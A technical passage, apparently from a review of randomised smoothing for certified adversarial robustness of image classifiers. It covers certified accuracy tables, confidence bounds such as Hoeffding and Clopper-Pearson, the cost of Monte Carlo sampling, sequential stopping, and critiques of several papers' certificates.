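| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | Noise training | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | Denoiser | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
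| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Noise training | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | Noise training | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | Denoiser | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 |

In 2018, PixelDP had a certified accuracy of 59% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.09. The denoiser method reaches 64.4% at a radius more than five times as large. Part of the improvement comes from the exact bound and part from much bigger models. The ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters, and the classifier behind it has 305 million.

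On CIFAR-10, the denoiser helps with weak noise, but at σ = 1.0, the strongest noise level, it does slightly worse than the 2019 networks at every radius above zero. The smaller number of draws explains little of this gap at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, where the vote shares needed are well below 100%. A more likely reason, which Hedayatnia and colleagues give, is that the classifier was not trained on the denoiser's mistakes.

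With a limited number of draws, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only a few multiples of σ, which is why the table contains zeros. Each noise level therefore suits only some radii. Sun and colleagues try to avoid this compromise by choosing the noise separately for each image, but keeping the certificate valid then takes extra care.

Results for 1-norm attacks are harder to compare. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise. At a 1-norm radius of 0.5, it is 55.7% with Laplace noise and the analysis of Lecuyer and colleagues, 60.4% with a later analysis of Laplace noise, and 69.8% with uniform noise. The paper's own method reaches 84.3%, and still has 76.1% at a radius of 3.0, where the other three are below 30%. But this method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear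 approximation of the network, so its radii are only as trustworthy as that approximation and shouldn't be ranked with exact certificates.

### Maximum-norm attacks in high dimension

The exact bound is larger than PixelDP's, but converting it to the maximum norm shrinks it by the same factor as before. In an image with d values, a 2-norm certificate of R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d.

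For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so certifying the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255 requires a 2-norm radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 7.3% at 1.75 for the denoiser method with σ = 1.0, and zero for the two weaker noise levels. The best adversarially trained model keeps a much higher accuracy of 75.28% under attack at the same budget, though without a proof that it holds against every attack. On ImageNet, where √d is about 388, even a 2-norm radius of 1.0 covers changes of only two thirds of a brightness step per value.

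A different type of noise probably won't solve the problem. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* cites three papers that prove the √d factor is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. One of them also found that Gaussian noise did better in practice than noise designed for the maximum norm. These results led the researchers to suspect that randomised smoothing may be inherently limited against maximum-norm attacks on large images. The proofs do not cover every defence that uses noise.

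Higher resolution doesn't always shrink the certified maximum-norm radius, because larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues consider an image with twice as many pixels along each side. If the network first averages every block of four pixels, noise of 2σ on the large image has the same effect as σ on the small one, and the certified 2-norm radius doubles. Since √d doubles too, the maximum-norm radius stays the same. The difficulty comes from extra pixels that add little useful information but give the attacker more places to make changes.

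*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* tries to remove such pixels in two steps:

1. Add noise to the image and let a small network compute a mask from the result. The mask gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask, add new noise, and classify a weighted average of the two noisy images.

The mask shrinks a maximum-norm attacker's changes in unimportant regions, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee. The important parts of the image therefore stay clearer.

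The benefit depends on how much of the image the mask can discard. The team placed CIFAR-10 pictures on larger, irrelevant backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels and tested 200 images with 50,000 draws per image. At σ = 1.0, accuracy without an attack was 56.3% with the adaptive mask, 33.8% with ordinary smoothing and 41.3% with the best alternative. Without the added backgrounds, the mask raised accuracy only from 48% to 49.3%.

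When the task was to tell whether a person's mouth was slightly open, the mask could exclude most of each photograph. With σ = 0.5, it raised certified accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 0.004, about one brightness step, from 45.0% to 79.3%. On unmodified ImageNet photographs, where the important parts are larger and more varied, certified accuracy rose only from 21.7% to 23.1% with σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0.005.

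The mask roughly doubles the time needed to certify a CIFAR-10 image, from 12 to 26 seconds. It offers no comparable gain against a 2-norm attacker, who can concentrate the whole perturbation on the pixels that the mask keeps.

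## How large is the sampling error, and how does it enter the certificate?

PixelDP's condition and the exact bound for Gaussian noise both use the true expected scores or vote shares, but a defender has only Monte Carlo estimates of them. To keep the certificate valid, the defender replaces each estimate with a confidence bound that errs in the attacker's favour.

### Why the raw average isn't enough

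Suppose a network labels 60% of all noisy copies of an image "cat" and 40% "dog". With Gaussian noise on the pixels, the exact bound certifies a radius of 0.25σ. A defender who takes five draws has a 7.8% chance of getting five votes for cat. The observed share is then 100%, and the formula for the bound returns an infinite radius. More draws reduce the error but don't remove it. With 100 draws, cat still has an 18% chance of getting at least 65 votes, and the formula then returns a radius of at least 0.39σ, which is about 50% too large.

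An average that is too high produces a guarantee that the proof doesn't support, while one that is too low only makes the radius smaller than it could be. A raw average is about as likely to be too high as too low, so roughly half of the radii computed this way would be too large.

### PixelDP's corrected condition

Lecuyer and colleagues therefore compare the lowest plausible score of the top class k with the highest plausible score of its rivals:

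lower bound on E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max upper bound on E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)·δ

This is the condition for exact scores with a confidence bound in place of each expected score. The simplest way to get the bounds is Hoeffding's inequality, which also served to certify Laplace noise against 2-norm attacks. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for being too low. The margin t follows in three steps:

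1. For one class, the chance of an error of at least t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nt²).
2. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. This rule is the union bound. For K classes it gives 2K·exp(−2nt²).
3. Let η be the desired confidence, so that 1 − η is the failure probability. Setting the total equal to 1 − η and solving for t gives

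t = √(ln(2K/(1 − η))/(2n))

With probability at least η, all K expected scores then lie within t of their averages. The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, and here they aren't, because the scores of all classes come from the same draws and add up to 1.

The earlier photograph had scores of 0.90 for cat and 0.06 for dog, with Laplace noise of scale 0.1 on the pixels. Suppose these scores are only averages, the network has ten classes, and the defender wants 95% confidence.

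| Draws | Margin t | Cat at least | Dog at most | Largest ε | Certified radius (1-norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.346 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 0.122 |
| Exact scores | 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.135 |

At 300 draws, sampling error reduces the certified radius by about 40%. Nearly all of this reduction comes from raising the dog score. Lowering the cat score to 0.80 alone would reduce ε only to 1.30, while raising the dog score to 0.16 alone would reduce it to 0.86. The dog score has the larger effect because the radius under Laplace noise depends on the ratio of the two scores, and a margin of 0.10 more than doubles the dog score of 0.06.

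The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, like the typical error of an average. The number of classes and the failure probability matter much less because they sit inside the logarithm. With 300 draws, ten classes and a 5% failure probability, the margin is 0.100. Going to a thousand classes widens it to 0.133, and cutting the failure probability to 0.1% instead widens it to 0.128.

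With Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, any error in the runner-up's score is multiplied by more than seven. Even a network that scored 1 for cat and 0 for everything else on all 300 draws would fail this test. Its lower bound for cat would be 0.90 and its upper bound for the runner-up would be 0.10, but it would need a lower bound of 0.924 to pass. With Hoeffding's inequality, that would take 319 draws.

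PixelDP searches for the largest attack size that meets the condition. This search doesn't increase the failure probability, because it uses the same bounds on the same scores for every candidate size.

### Bounds for graded scores and for votes

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which each score is either 0 or 1 and varies as much as possible. Graded scores often vary much less. The empirical Bernstein bound, which PixelDP takes from Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, exploits this by measuring the variance V of the sampled scores. Its margin is

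t = √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7 · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

where β is the failure probability allotted to one bound. In the example, β is 0.05 divided among 20 bounds, or 0.0025. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, recommends this kind of bound for graded scores with low variance, but prints the formula with ln(1/β). That makes the margin slightly too small, because the proof also has to allow for error in the measured variance.

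The second term doesn't depend on the variance. At 25 draws it is 0.65, which makes the bound useless. At 300 draws it is 0.052, and the total margin is smaller than Hoeffding's when the scores' standard deviation is below about 0.23.

Votes allow a different method because the number of votes for a class follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, and the only unknown is the class's true share. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses this distribution directly. Its lower bound is the share at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes is β. Its upper bound is the share at which the probability of getting at most that number is β.

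The table compares the three bounds at 300 draws, with averages of 0.90 for cat and 0.06 for dog. The Bernstein row assumes standard deviations of 0.16 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and the Clopper-Pearson row assumes 270 votes for cat and 18 for dog.

| Bound | Cat at least | Dog at most | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.84 | 0.11 | 1.02 |

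Clopper-Pearson has its greatest advantage when the vote share is near 0 or 1. If all 300 votes go to cat, its lower bound is 0.980, compared with 0.948 for the Bernstein bound with zero variance and 0.900 for Hoeffding's. With many draws, the Bernstein bound on graded scores can be tighter. At 10,000 draws, its margin is about 0.003 for scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, whereas the Clopper-Pearson margin for a vote share of 90% is about 0.009.

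Voting also changes the averages. If every draw gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, but cat gets all the votes. When Lecuyer and colleagues switched PixelDP from graded scores to votes, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose. They attribute this to the tighter bounds and the wider gap between the classes. Accuracy under actual attacks was slightly lower with votes, so the higher certified accuracy doesn't mean the classifier became more robust.

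Sampling error affects certificates much more than predicted labels. Yan and colleagues certified a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 using votes and Clopper-Pearson bounds at 95% confidence. Increasing the number of draws from 300 to 1,000 raised its ordinary accuracy only from 81.14% to 81.20%, but raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from 51.65% to 56.30%. A rough average is usually enough to identify the top class, but a certificate depends on how far ahead that class provably is.

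### Choosing the class on one sample and bounding it on another

Cohen and colleagues avoid bounding every class. Their procedure for Gaussian noise on the pixels is as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, count the votes for that class, and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound p on its true share, with a failure probability of α = 0.001.
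3. If p is above ½, return the class with a certified radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The shares add up to 1, so no other class can have more than 1 − p. One bound therefore covers all the classes, and the number of classes doesn't affect the result.

This simplification reduces the certified radius only slightly if most of the remaining votes go to a single rival, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. The reduction can be large if the votes are spread out. Suppose the top class has a true share of 45% and no rival has more than 10%. The formula with both shares would give a certified radius of 0.58σ, but this procedure abstains because 45% is less than half.

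A wrong guess in the first step rarely leads to a false certificate. If the chosen class isn't the top class, its true share is at most ½, so the second step certifies it with probability at most α. The main risk of a small first sample is therefore an unnecessary abstention.

The second step needs fresh draws because the share of votes won by the top class in a sample is probably higher than its true share. If ten classes each have a true share of 10%, the top class in 100 draws typically gets about 15 votes. A bound for a class chosen in advance doesn't allow for this overestimate.

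In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, reusing the first sample would at most roughly double the failure probability. Suppose two classes are tied at exactly ½. For a class fixed in advance, the lower bound exceeds ½ with probability at most α. If the defender instead picks whichever class is ahead on the same draws, either class can cause the error, so the limit becomes 2α. Further classes add almost nothing, because at most two can have true shares near ½.

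PixelDP uses the same draws to choose the class and to compute its bounds. This is valid because the union bound covers the upper and lower bounds of every class at once, including whichever class wins.

For an image that needs a label but no certificate, Cohen and colleagues use a test that needs less computation. They count the votes for the top two classes and calculate the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is above α, the classifier abstains. With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions from 12% of images to 1% but raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%, so the classifier mislabelled most of the images it no longer abstained on.

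### The attacked image has sampling error too

If the corrected condition holds, the exact averaged classifier keeps its label with a probability of at least η. Lecuyer and colleagues state instead that the classifier based on the computed averages is robust with that probability. Their proof applies the stability bound to the computed averages for the altered image, but the bound covers only expected scores. The label that a user sees for an altered image comes from new draws, which have their own sampling error.

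The difference between the exact classifier and an average over random draws matters most near the edge of the certified radius. In the example with 300 draws and Hoeffding bounds, an attack of size 0.080 could bring the expected scores of both cat and dog to about 0.36. The exact classifier would only just reach a tie, but an average over 300 new draws would favour dog about half the time.

A defender can extend the guarantee to the computed label by requiring a larger lead. Each of the two new averages can be off by 0.10, so the expected cat score has to stay at least 0.20 ahead after the attack. This reduces the certified radius from 0.080 to 0.053. The new draws also add a 5% chance that the guarantee fails on any given altered image. Most networks do better than the worst case in the proof, so the computed label will usually survive somewhat larger attacks.

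Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to create a near tie, which makes the classifier abstain most of the time. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a minimum lead.

### The number of draws limits the radius

If a network labels every noisy copy "cat", the true certified radius is infinite. A finite sample can't establish this. A class with a true share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound after a unanimous vote is the p at which pⁿ = α. This is α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n draws can certify is

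R = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001, the limits are as follows.

| Draws | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 draws, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million.

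This ceiling produced the zeros in the earlier table of certified accuracy. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however robust the network is. Certifying a radius close to the ceiling also requires nearly unanimous votes. For example, Sun and colleagues tested denoisers with 10,000 draws, which allows at most three dissenting votes for a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 draws, about 100 dissenting votes would be allowed, a share more than three times as large.

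No other analysis of the same n votes can give a bound above α^(1/n) at the same confidence. Suppose a method returned a higher bound L after a unanimous vote. A class with a true share just below L would get a unanimous vote with probability nearly Lⁿ, and the bound would then be false. Because L is larger than α^(1/n), this probability would exceed α.

This casts doubt on the results that Liang reports for a new method on CIFAR-10. The new method certifies 53.8% of images at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, while the standard method, which uses a union bound over the classes, certifies none. With 100 draws and α = 0.001, removing a union bound over ten classes raises the largest certifiable radius only from 1.35σ to 1.50σ. A gain of this size can't take it from below 3.0 to at least 4.5.

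The failure probability α has little effect on the ceiling. At 100,000 draws, making α a hundred times smaller lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed when they varied α.

### One image or a whole test set

The 95% confidence applies to each image separately. In a test set of 10,000 images, the bounds may therefore fail on up to 500 images on average, and the certificate for any of these images may be false. At α = 0.001, the average is at most 10. The actual number of false certificates is probably lower, because Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson bounds usually fail at a rate below α, and the network may be robust at the stated radius even when a bound fails.

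Certified accuracy counts certificates as if all of them were true. Cohen and colleagues call this figure "approximate" and derive a correction. Suppose that a fraction q of m test images are correctly classified and certified at some radius, and that the noise draws for different images are independent. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

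(1/(1 − α)) · (q − α − √(2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))

The second term inside the brackets subtracts the expected share of false certificates, and the last two terms allow for there being more than expected. In one of their ImageNet experiments, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 images at a radius of 0.5. With α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers this to 48.0%. They consider such differences negligible and report uncorrected figures.

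The correction is larger at 95% confidence per image. It lowers the certified accuracy that Yan and colleagues report for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from 51.65% to 48.2%, again with ρ = 0.001. Certified accuracies from the two papers are therefore not quite comparable, even at the same radius.

The correction applies only to the images in the test set. It doesn't account for how well they represent other images, which may matter more when the test set is small. For a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, the standard error from the choice of images is 2.2 percentage points, about twice the correction.

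A defender who wants all the certificates to be true at once can apply the union bound to the images as well. For 10,000 images, Cohen and colleagues' procedure would then use α = 0.0000001 for each image instead of 0.001. At 100,000 draws, this lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. The correction affects PixelDP more because PixelDP uses fewer draws. With Hoeffding bounds, ten classes and 300 draws, the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.16, and bringing it back to 0.10 takes about 2.5 times as many draws.

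The failure probability also applies to each submission separately, so resubmitting an image can eventually produce a false certificate as well as a wrong label. If the bounds actually failed 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would exceed one half after 14 submissions. Lecuyer and colleagues identify only one other way to raise this chance, which is to gain control of the system's source of randomness.

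### Drawing the noise around one fixed sample

Confidence bounds are useful only if the draws come from the noise distribution that the proof assumes. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, use a different distribution. Their system, StoBatch, adds Laplace noise to the pixels and after the first layer to keep the training data private and to certify predictions. To limit the loss of privacy, it draws the noise once and reuses it throughout training. The network adapts to that one sample, so fresh noise of the same strength can greatly reduce its accuracy at prediction time.

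Phan and colleagues therefore centre the prediction noise on the stored training sample and divide its scale by ψ, which is 2 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Their formula for the certified radius still uses the full scale. They argue that the certificate remains valid because the network becomes robust during training, and because the average converges to the network's score at the stored sample.

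Neither argument holds. The proof depends on the noise at prediction time, not on the training. The average converges to the expected score under the narrower noise, which in a nonlinear network can be quite different from the score at the stored sample. If it did converge to the score at the stored sample, the result would be a deterministic network with a fixed pattern added to its inputs, which has no certificate from noise.

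Centring the noise on a fixed sample is harmless in itself, because adding the same pattern to two images doesn't change the distance between them. The smaller scale breaks the certificate. For example, suppose there is no fixed pattern, the averages are exact, and an image consists of a single pixel with value 0. The network gives cat a score of 1 below 0.05 and dog a score of 1 above it. The averaged classifier then changes its label at 0.05, whatever the scale of the noise.

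| Scale of the noise drawn | Scale used in the formula | Average cat score | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.284 |

The first two rows are valid, since both radii are below the true distance of 0.05. The third row combines the high score under weak noise with the formula for strong noise, as StoBatch does with ψ = 10, and gives a radius more than five times the true distance. Taking more draws would not fix this, because it would only tighten the confidence bound around 0.997, and the proof for the stronger noise requires the score under that noise, which is 0.70.

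The simplest correction is to use the actual scale of the noise in the formula. Both of StoBatch's noise layers are weaker than the formula assumes by a factor of ψ, so the certified radii would be half as large on MNIST and a tenth as large on CIFAR-10. This affects one of the paper's main comparisons, which is with PixelDP. As the size of the maximum-norm attack on MNIST rises from 0.05 to 0.6, StoBatch's reported certified accuracy falls only from 84.3% to 72.4%, while PixelDP's falls from 94.2% to 9.1% under three of the four attacks. StoBatch's figures rely on the uncorrected radii, so they don't establish that it can certify robustness to larger attacks than PixelDP can.

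Phan and colleagues also consider using a huge number of full-strength draws, but reject this solution as impractical. More draws would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't fix the low accuracy, which comes from training the network on only one noise sample. PixelDP avoids this problem by drawing new noise at every training step.

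## How many samples are enough, and can the cost be cut?

Lecuyer and colleagues found that PixelDP needed about 25 draws to pick a label and about 300 to certify it. On their hardware, a single draw took 0.01 seconds and 300 draws took 0.42 seconds. Later work uses up to 100,000 draws per image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) put the time at about 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 photographs in the validation set. Researchers usually certify only about 500 test images, which takes about 15 hours at that speed.

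The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes about four times as many. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, narrowing the confidence interval for the top class's vote share to 0.02 took about 49,000 draws on average, and narrowing it to 0.01 took about 198,000. But when the vote is nearly unanimous, halving the remaining uncertainty takes only about twice as many draws.

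Most images don't need this precision. If the true share is 10 percentage points from the share a radius requires, the average of 1,000 draws has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of falling on the wrong side, so the other 99,000 draws are unnecessary.

### A slightly better interval

The Clopper-Pearson bound is a little too cautious because votes come in whole numbers. With two draws and a failure probability of 5%, its only possible values are 0, 0.025 and 0.224, for zero, one and two votes. The bound is wrong 1% of the time instead of 5% if the true share is 0.1, and never wrong if the true share is above 0.224.

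Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses up this slack with one extra random number, W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the class gets k votes, the new lower bound is the smallest share for which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) > α

Setting W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, and smaller values of W give higher bounds. The new bound fails with probability exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other interval at the same confidence is more likely to rule out a share that is too low.

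After a unanimous vote, the bound is (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n), so the certified radius can exceed the ceiling for bounds computed from the votes alone. The gain is usually small. With W = ½ and α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ at 100 draws and from 3.81σ to 3.84σ at 100,000.

If the vote is unanimous and W falls below α, the method gives a bound of 1 and an infinite certified radius, whatever the network. The failure probability allows for this, but nobody who saw W would trust that certificate. The defender must draw W only once, since redrawing it until the radius looked good would break the guarantee.

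### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Stopping early could save many more samples, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose cat and dog are exactly tied, so the true radius is zero, and a defender working at 95% confidence stops as soon as the lower bound for cat exceeds ½. Five cat votes out of five are enough, and the probability of getting them is 3.1%. Seven or more out of eight are also enough, with a probability of 3.5%. Either test alone is within the 5% limit, but a defender who checks after five draws and, if necessary, again after eight has a 5.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Checking after every draw raises the chance to 7.9% by the 13th, and a defender who keeps drawing indefinitely is certain to get a false certificate eventually.

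The opposite problem is that 100,000 draws can be slightly too few. The defender can't simply add more and test again, because the first test has already used up the whole allowed failure probability.

A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives an interval after every draw, and the probability that any of these intervals is wrong is at most α, so the defender can check the interval at any time and stop for any reason. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

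The first computes a new interval only when the number of draws reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the old one in between. The k-th interval has a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. With α = 0.001, the interval at 131,072 draws (k = 17) has a failure probability of α/306, which makes a Hoeffding margin about 35% wider than that of a single interval computed with the full α.

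The second uses an imaginary betting game. To test whether the true share could be p, the defender starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on every draw, part on a vote for the class and part against. A winning bet on the class pays 1/p times the stake, and a winning bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true share, the game is fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. If the money does reach 1/α, the defender rules out p. The fraction bet on the class is (H + ½)/(t + 1), where H is the number of votes it has received in the t draws so far. This fraction doesn't depend on p, so one series of bets tests every possible share at once.

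For example, suppose every draw votes for cat and α = 0.001. The game for p = ½ reaches 1,000 units after 13 votes, whereas an ordinary bound, with the number of draws fixed in advance, would exceed ½ after 10. Being able to stop at any time requires three extra votes here.

Voráček tested both sequences on CIFAR-10, where the task was to decide whether each image could be certified at a given 2-norm radius. The baseline is a 2022 method that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws in turn and splits the failure probability evenly among the four attempts. The table shows the average number of draws per image for two separately trained networks.

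| Network | Radius | 2022 method | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First | 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Second | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Second | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Second | 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

The betting method needed 17% to 73% fewer draws than the 2022 method, and 25 to 190 times fewer than a fixed budget of 100,000. On the first network it took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for the 2022 method. The saving varies with how many images lie close to the threshold. An image exactly on the threshold would keep the procedure running forever, so a real system needs a limit on the number of draws.

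Better statistics can't reduce the cost much further. The width of any confidence sequence must, in the worst case, be at least proportional to

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln n)/n)

and the doubling method achieves this up to a constant factor. The betting method has ln n in place of ln ln n, which is worse in the long run, although it usually needed fewer draws in the experiments.

These savings also apply only when checking whether one chosen radius can be certified. A defender who wants the largest certifiable radius still needs the full number of draws.

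### Paying for fewer classes

Cohen and colleagues' procedure bounds only the top class's probability, so it abstains whenever that class has less than half of the votes. Bounding each class's probability separately avoids this, but the union bound then divides the allowed failure probability by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet.

Delattre and colleagues divide it among a few groups of classes instead. They take 100 pilot draws and form three groups: the top class, the runner-up, and everything else. As long as "everything else" has more votes than the runner-up, they keep moving its largest class into its own group. They then take 10,000 fresh draws and bound each group's share. ImageNet photographs typically needed three to five groups.

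Voráček suggests splitting the failure probability α evenly between the top class and the rival with the most votes. This is valid if separate draws have already determined the top class, because a certificate then needs only an upper bound on the largest true rival share. The rival with that share is one fixed class, even if nobody knows which, so its own upper bound fails with a probability of at most α/2. The rival with the most votes has a bound at least as high, so the remaining classes need none of the failure probability. Delattre and colleagues object that these intervals don't have the claimed coverage, because the choice of classes depends on the draws, but the bound on the largest share holds regardless of which rival gets the most votes.

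The table compares the certified radii for two vote patterns with 10,000 draws, 1,000 classes and α = 0.001. In the second pattern, the top class gets 45% of the votes, five rivals get 10% each, and the rest share 5%.

| Votes | Top class only | Every class | Groups | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 3.20σ | 2.99σ | 3.16σ | 3.17σ |
| 45%, spread-out rivals | abstains | 0.51σ | 0.52σ | 0.53σ |

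Grouping thus comes close to the better of the two older methods in each case. Delattre and colleagues found the same on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet because it has more classes. Most of the benefit over the standard procedure comes from using the runner-up's share at all.

### Predicting the vote with a second network

Better statistics can reduce the number of samples only so far, so two methods from 2026 replace most of the sampling with information learned from other images. An ordinary certificate limits the chance of failure for each image separately, but these methods limit only the average failure rate over images, which is called a marginal guarantee. With 100,000 images and a marginal failure rate of 1%, the same 1,000 images could get a false certificate every time, and all of them could be photographs taken at night.

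RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the vote:

1. Classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share of votes for each class.
2. Train the second network to predict these shares from the clean image. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and only its last layer changes.
3. On a separate set of images, measure how far the predicted top share exceeds a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true share. Choose an offset that covers this excess for most of the images, such as 95%.
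4. For a new image, run the second network once, subtract the offset from its top share, and put the result into the usual formula for the radius.

RRISE replaces 10,000 runs per image with one, but preparing its training data takes 500 million to a billion runs. Compared with taking 10,000 draws per image, it uses less total computation only after certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images. Compared with adaptive methods that average 1,500 to 3,200 draws, it must certify 165,000 to 425,000 images.

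Park and colleagues report that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary sampling. That comparison allows a failure rate of 25%. At stricter failure rates, the size of the offset limits the radius. Since a predicted share can't exceed 1, subtracting an offset of 0.40 leaves at most 0.60, which limits the radius to 0.25σ. An offset of 0.5 or more leaves no radius. The table gives the largest possible radius for each reported offset.

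| Dataset | 25% failure rate | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | no limit | no limit | 1.5σ | 0.6σ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1σ | 1.1σ | 0.8σ | 0.3σ |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0σ | 0.2σ | none | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.3σ | 0.4σ | 0.1σ | none |

By comparison, 10,000 ordinary draws can certify up to 3.3σ at a failure probability of 1%. Yet RRISE's reported certified accuracy is the same at all four levels (33.91% on CIFAR-100), even where no image can have a positive radius. It was evidently calculated without the offset, so it doesn't show that RRISE preserves certified accuracy.

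The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which isn't true of an image that an attacker has already altered. The second network receives the image without noise, so an attacker may be able to raise the share it predicts directly. An ordinary certificate remains valid for an altered image.

### Proxy certificates

The proxy certificates that Zargarbashi and colleagues published in November 2026 allow for altered images. The defender collects a few hundred unlabelled images and runs the full certificate, with 2,000 draws, on each. The defender then adds one draw of noise to each image, records the network's score for the predicted class, and sets a threshold so that very few of the images without a certificate score above it. To certify a new image, the defender takes the majority vote over 50 noisy copies as the label, scores that label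 on one more noisy copy, and accepts it if the score exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee is that, on average, an attacker can change the label and still get it accepted for at most 5% of images. Because the score comes from a noisy copy, the half-space argument behind the exact Gaussian bound limits how much an attacker can raise the chance of acceptance. To allow for an attack of size r, the defender calibrates the threshold to a stricter rate:

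Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% at a radius of 0.25 and 0.4% at 0.5. Larger radii therefore need a higher threshold and more calibration images, at least 62 for a radius of 0.25 and 244 for 0.5. A radius of 0.75 needs at least about 1,200, more than the 200 to 500 that Zargarbashi and colleagues used.

The table shows their ImageNet results with a ResNet-50. The last column gives the average number of runs if the defender falls back on the full certificate whenever the proxy gives no answer.

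| Radius | Certified accuracy, full (2,000 runs) | Certified accuracy, proxy (51 runs) | Runs with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | – |

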